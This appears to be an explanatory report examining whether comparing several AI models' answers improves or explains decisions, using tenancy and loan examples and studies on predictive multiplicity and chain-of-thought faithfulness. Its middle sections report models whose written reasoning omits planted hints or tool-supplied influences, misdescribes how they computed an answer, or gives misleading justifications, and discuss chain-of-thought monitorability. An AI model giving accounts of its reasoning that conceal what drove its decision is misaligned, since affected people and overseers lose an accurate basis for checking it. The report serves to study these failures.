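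In the next experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from other people, and others that it came from another AI model. The results were similar, so the content of the opinion seems to have mattered more than its supposed source. That gives some reason to expect a similar trade-off when two AI models disagree, at least on simple judgements like these.

Reducing over-reliance can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions from tenants correctly. Staff accept 90% of its right answers and reject 50% of its wrong ones, so they make 72 + 10 = 82 correct decisions. With a second opinion, they reject 70% of the wrong answers but accept only 85% of the right ones, so they still make 68 + 14 = 82 correct decisions.

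In general, if the agent is right with probability a, each percentage point of right answers that staff stop accepting must be offset by

a / (1 − a)

extra percentage points of wrong answers rejected. That is 4 points when the agent is right 80% of the time and 19 points when it is right 95% of the time. As agents improve, false alarms therefore become more costly compared with the errors a second opinion catches. Errors can differ in cost, of course. If a wrong reply might cost a tenant her deposit and a needless check takes five minutes, staff should accept more false alarms than this formula suggests.

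Further analysis by Lu and colleagues also suggests that second opinions had limited benefit mainly because they often disagreed with the AI model when it was right. In the last experiment, with 336 people, some participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Among all participants, including those who never asked, the results resembled the earlier ones, except that second opinions no longer slowed decisions. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI model relatively often. The researchers compared them with similar people who had seen no second opinions, but people who choose to ask may still differ in ways that this comparison misses.

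Users are also unlikely to request a comparison when the model's answer is wrong but sounds confident. An agent could instead compare the models in the background and show the second opinion only when the difference is likely to matter, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

### Showing the difference that matters

People already compare models for reasons other than catching mistakes. In interviews for *LLMartini* (2025), a study of a tool that combines models' answers, users rated the need to consult more than one model at 5.53 out of 7. They typically looked over the structure of the answers first, then compared similarities and differences, and many merged parts of several answers into one. They valued this most for writing and other creative work, but saw little variation between models on questions with fixed answers.

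That habit works better for a podcast script than for a tenancy question. Two letters with the same structure can differ by one number, and a person who skims both may miss the difference. Merging them could also produce a letter that combines one model's notice period with the other's legal reference.

Lee and colleagues identified several types of inconsistency in 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses. Two responses can have different main answers, or the same main answer with different details. One can also include more details than the other, or expand on the same details. Most often in their sample, only the wording differed. These findings suggest that a tool should show conflicting main answers first and leave paraphrases unmarked, because marking every difference equally would draw attention to many harmless changes in wording.

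Highlighting similarities can also mislead. Swoopes and colleagues gave matching colours to sentences with similar structure and meaning, which helped some participants but not others to read ten answers. Two sentences that differ only in the notice period would probably get the same colour. For the tenant's letter, the display should mark the two numbers and show the clause cited in each answer.

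Another option is to present the arguments for both answers. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024) tested this with a single model, which explained why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they did not check claims significantly better than people who used a search engine. Adding a model's explanations to search results did not improve on the search results alone. The study had only 16 people in each condition, according to Kim and colleagues, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, an agency with limited screen space should probably prioritize the link to the signed amendment over a third model's explanation.

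## Whether a comparison of models explains a decision

A person can read several models' answers carefully and still not know where the final decision came from. Suppose a bank's agent sends a loan application to three models. The applicant has no savings and no guarantor, started her job eight months ago, and seems to have missed two credit card payments. Models A and B answer "decline", model C answers "approve", and a consolidator writes a letter refusing the loan. If the applicant asks why, Bandara and colleagues would treat the three stored answers as the explanation, but whether those answer her question depends on what she wants to know.

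### What an explanation is for

| What the applicant asks | What the three answers show | What would tell her more |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the decision? | Two models declined and one approved | Remove one fact from the application and rerun the same model |
| What would have changed it? | A different model might have approved the loan | Add something she could obtain, such as a guarantor, and rerun the same model |
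| Are the reasons good ones? | Nothing, unless the models also gave reasons | Check each reason against her records and the bank's lending policy |
| How far should anyone trust it? | The decision depends on the choice of model | Compare the models' past decisions with what borrowers went on to repay |

A comparison keeps the application the same and changes the model. To find out which facts mattered to model A, the bank has to keep model A and change the application. Replacing A with C changes the training data, the design and everything else about the model at once, so the bank can't tell which of these changed the answer.

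A plain majority vote would be the one exception, because the stored answers would fully explain the last step of the bank's decision. Two votes beat one, and a different answer from A or B would have reversed the decision. The applicant still wouldn't know why A and B declined. With a consolidator, even the last step is unclear until someone changes a stored answer and reruns the consolidator.

### Equally good models, different decisions

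Several models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes it as the existence of many different but equally good models. Breiman was concerned that such models can explain the data differently, and that their accuracy doesn't show which explanation is correct.

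In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied predictive multiplicity, in which models of nearly equal accuracy make conflicting predictions about the same person. The next table presents their 100-case example as loans, with 25 past borrowers in each row. It compares four rules, each of which gives points for savings and for a guarantor and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. No rule of this kind can fit the invented repayments perfectly, but these four fit them as closely as possible.

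| Savings | Guarantor | Repaid | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Decline | Decline | Decline | Approve |
| No | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve | Decline | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve | Decline | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | No | Approve | Decline | Decline | Decline |

Each rule is correct for 75 of the 100 borrowers, but any two rules disagree on 50 of them. Marx and colleagues call this a discrepancy of 50%, the largest share of decisions that could change if the bank switched to an equally good rule. The ambiguity, the share of borrowers whose decision would change under at least one such switch, is 100%.

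The applicant has neither savings nor a guarantor, so Rules 1, 2 and 3 all lead to a rejection. To get the loan, she would need either savings or a guarantor under Rule 1, a guarantor under Rule 2, and savings under Rule 3. Someone who saw only the matching decisions couldn't tell her what to do next.

A majority vote among the four rules would be right about all 100 borrowers, because only one rule is wrong in each row. A comparison can therefore produce the right decision for every borrower without giving the applicant an explanation.

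More accurate models leave less room for this kind of conflict. When there are two possible decisions, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases. But disagreement can still be common in practice. In data on whether criminal defendants reoffended, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of people. The predictions for 44% of people depended on the choice of model.

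Comparing models is most useful for the applicant's last question, how far to trust the decision. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) suggests that people could decline to use a prediction about someone if they know that competing models give conflicting predictions for that person. Developers who find many such conflicts might reconsider using the system at all.

A panel of three language models gives weaker evidence than these calculations. Marx and colleagues searched every possible model of one simple type, so they could count all the people affected. If three language models all decline the loan, a fourth that is just as good might still approve it. A split is also hard to interpret unless the models are about equally accurate. If model C is bad at judging loans, its approval doesn't mean the applicant's case was close.

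### Reasons written by the models

Supporters of panels could reply that models give reasons as well as answers. Model A might write that two missed payments made the loan too risky. Many models also write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the answer. If this text accurately described what produced each answer, the bank could store it as an explanation of all three decisions.

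In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what a model's written reasoning would need in order to explain its decision. The conclusion must depend on each step, and the text must include every factor that mattered. They also look for sound reasoning, but less strictly, since a model can describe bad reasoning accurately.

A model's account of its reasoning can omit or misdescribe how it reached an answer. In one experiment, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size alongside a calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits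 and carrying the one.

Many researchers rely on such accounts anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. The central claims of 217 papers, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, depended on the written reasoning being faithful.

The models in those experiments are now old, and the test with planted suggestions is disputed. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can leave out a suggestion and still be faithful in what it includes. For some models, other tests judged more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning to be faithful. When the researchers allowed more computation, the share of reasoning that mentioned the suggestion rose to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but it is less reassuring for the loan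 applicant, because the missing factor might be her postcode.

Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence on its answer also depends on where that influence came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They planted signs of a person's preferences, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool. For answers that followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model's reasoning did so less often when the preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

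Asking the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help, since it narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence for seven models but widened it for four. Gema and colleagues measured what the reasoning recorded but did not test whether it produced the answer. Their finding is still a concern for agents, which get much of their information through tools. If the applicant's file contained an old email in which a branch manager complained about young borrowers, the email might influence a model without the model's reasoning showing that influence.

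*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what developers had disclosed by October 2026 and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though results are improving in its more powerful models.

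OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, but a strong model probably doesn't need written steps to assess a one-page loan application. A bank may therefore have the least reason to trust the stated reasoning for the simple decisions it would most like to automate.

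### Reasons that help with prediction

An imperfect explanation can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from whether it helps people predict the model's outputs. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs an explanation that helps with prediction.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this in 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Other models then tried to predict its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

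gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, so each model's explanations contained some useful information. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve. It let the car go straight and kill four men, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

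A bank can run the same kind of check on a single decision. If model A's stated reason for declining an application is the missed payments, staff can delete them from a copy of the application and run model A on it several times. If the result is still a decline, the missed payments were not the deciding factor, and the bank shouldn't tell the applicant that they were.

### The consolidator's explanation

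The consolidator writes the applicant's letter and has seen only the text of the other models' answers, so when it explains why model A declined, it is interpreting that model's words. Mayne and colleagues tested something similar by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five model families, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models.

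The drop is small, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from general knowledge of what matters in such cases. Another model can plausibly explain why lenders refuse people like the applicant, and its explanation will often be right, but it can also be wrong about her case without anything in the letter showing it. A real consolidator has a harder task than the models in this test because it must also account for conflicting answers.

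The consolidator's explanation of its own choice is as doubtful as any other model's. It may write that A and B had better evidence when it actually followed the majority or was influenced by whichever answer came first in its prompt. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which the order of multiple-choice options changed older models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned the order. The bank could test for this by shuffling the three answers and rerunning the consolidator. If the decision changes more often than it does with the order fixed, the order is part of the cause, even if the letter gives a different reason.

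### Finding the disputed step

The strongest argument for calling the comparison an explanation is that written reasons can help someone assess a decision even if they don't describe how the model reached it. Suppose models A and B count two missed payments in a loan application, while C counts one and marks the other entry as a duplicate. Comparing these reasons shows the loan officer which fact to check, and the officer can verify it in a minute by opening the account.

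Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that looks for such points automatically:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings into a tree. Reasoning that the agents share forms a common path, and the path forks where they differ.
3. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It checks facts, logic and the conditions of the problem, then chooses a branch.
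4. If the auditor is unsure, the system keeps several branches open and compares the full solutions at the end.

In a math problem about pizza, one branch lumped cheese and pepperoni slices together even though the pizzas differed in size. Another counted Kate, who wasn't part of the group. The auditor rejected both branches and found the correct answer, which a majority vote had missed. Anyone who reads the record can see which steps were wrong and judge whether the auditor was right to reject them.

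Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor with five ways of organising a group of agents. On average, its accuracy was 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote. The gain comes from problems on which the majority is wrong but some agent is right. A vote fails all of these by definition, while AgentAuditor chose the right answer for 65% of them on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and 82% on AMC, a mathematics competition. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97% of the time on GSM8K and 92% on AMC.

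It is less clear that the tree improves on a judge model that reads every solution in full. The judge scored 73% on the AMC problems that the majority got wrong, but the reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 11 problems, so the two methods may differ by just one problem. For GSM8K, the paper's table lists the judge's score as 6.7%, but the text describes it as about nine points below AgentAuditor's, which would make it around 56%.

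AgentAuditor also checks only the places where the models' reasoning diverges. If all three models misread an entry in the applicant's account the same way, AgentAuditor doesn't check it. It could also miss a real difference by merging "one missed payment" and "two missed payments" into one step because the wording is so similar.

The experiments used small Llama and Qwen models, and the agents in each test appear to have been copies of one model. Answers from a panel of commercial models might diverge in more places and for less important reasons. There might also be less reasoning to compare because, as Davies and Bearman note, developers have reasons to keep raw reasoning private, such as stopping rivals from training on it.

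### Disagreement over values

Sometimes the models' answers agree on the facts. Suppose all three state that the applicant has been in her job for eight months and has missed one payment, and they differ only on whether that is enough to refuse her. Whether it is enough depends on how much risk the bank will accept to give new borrowers a chance, which no bank statement can settle.

In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue that some disagreement reflects values rather than error, and that forcing a consensus may hide it. They sort cases by whether the agents give similar reasons and whether they reach the same decision. If the reasons are similar but the decisions differ, the agents probably understand the case the same way but weigh it differently, so a person should decide. If both differ, the agents may not have understood the case, so the system should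 first look for more context.

A follow-up, Wawer and Chudziak's *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), tested the scheme on 1,000 posts from a collection of possible hate speech. Five agents decided whether to keep or remove each post. All five ran on GPT-5.4-Nano, but each had a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The table shows how much human reviewers disagreed about the same posts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Decisions count as the same when at least four agents agree.

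| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Proposed action | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Decide automatically | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations | 197 | 0.34 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | Refer to a person | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about the posts for which the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions, as the theory predicts. However, 0.81 is not far above 0.73, and in the earlier test of 600 posts the two figures were even closer, at 0.78 and 0.75. Most of the variation in the table depends on whether the agents' decisions match, which a simple count of votes would also show.

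Looking at the reasons helped identify the posts that divided people most. The four-way scheme did this with an F1 score of 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for the spread of votes alone. Results were similar when the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or MiniMax M3 instead. However, under the proposed policy, the system would decide the posts in the first row without a person, even though people disagreed about them much more than about the posts in the second row. With only 41 posts in the study, that gap may not appear in a larger sample.

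The agents differed in their priorities because the researchers had told them to. When all five received the same instructions, the method no longer did better than simply measuring how much their reasons differed. Models from several companies would also differ in knowledge and ability, so if they gave similar reasons but made different decisions, that might be a weaker sign of a conflict over values.

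Wawer and Chudziak also accept that their method can't distinguish a conflict over values from missing context, or from reasons that a model made up after deciding. One post accused "these people" of destroying everything "we" had built. The agents focused on harm and community standards chose to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law chose to keep it. They may have had different priorities, but they might also have agreed if the post had made clear who "these people" were.

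To investigate the split, the bank could add an explicit lending policy to the prompt, for example that one missed payment in a year is not a reason to refuse, and run all three models again. The researchers did not try this. If the models now agree, the original split was probably about priorities. The bank could then tell the applicant that her refusal depended on a policy question it had left to the models.
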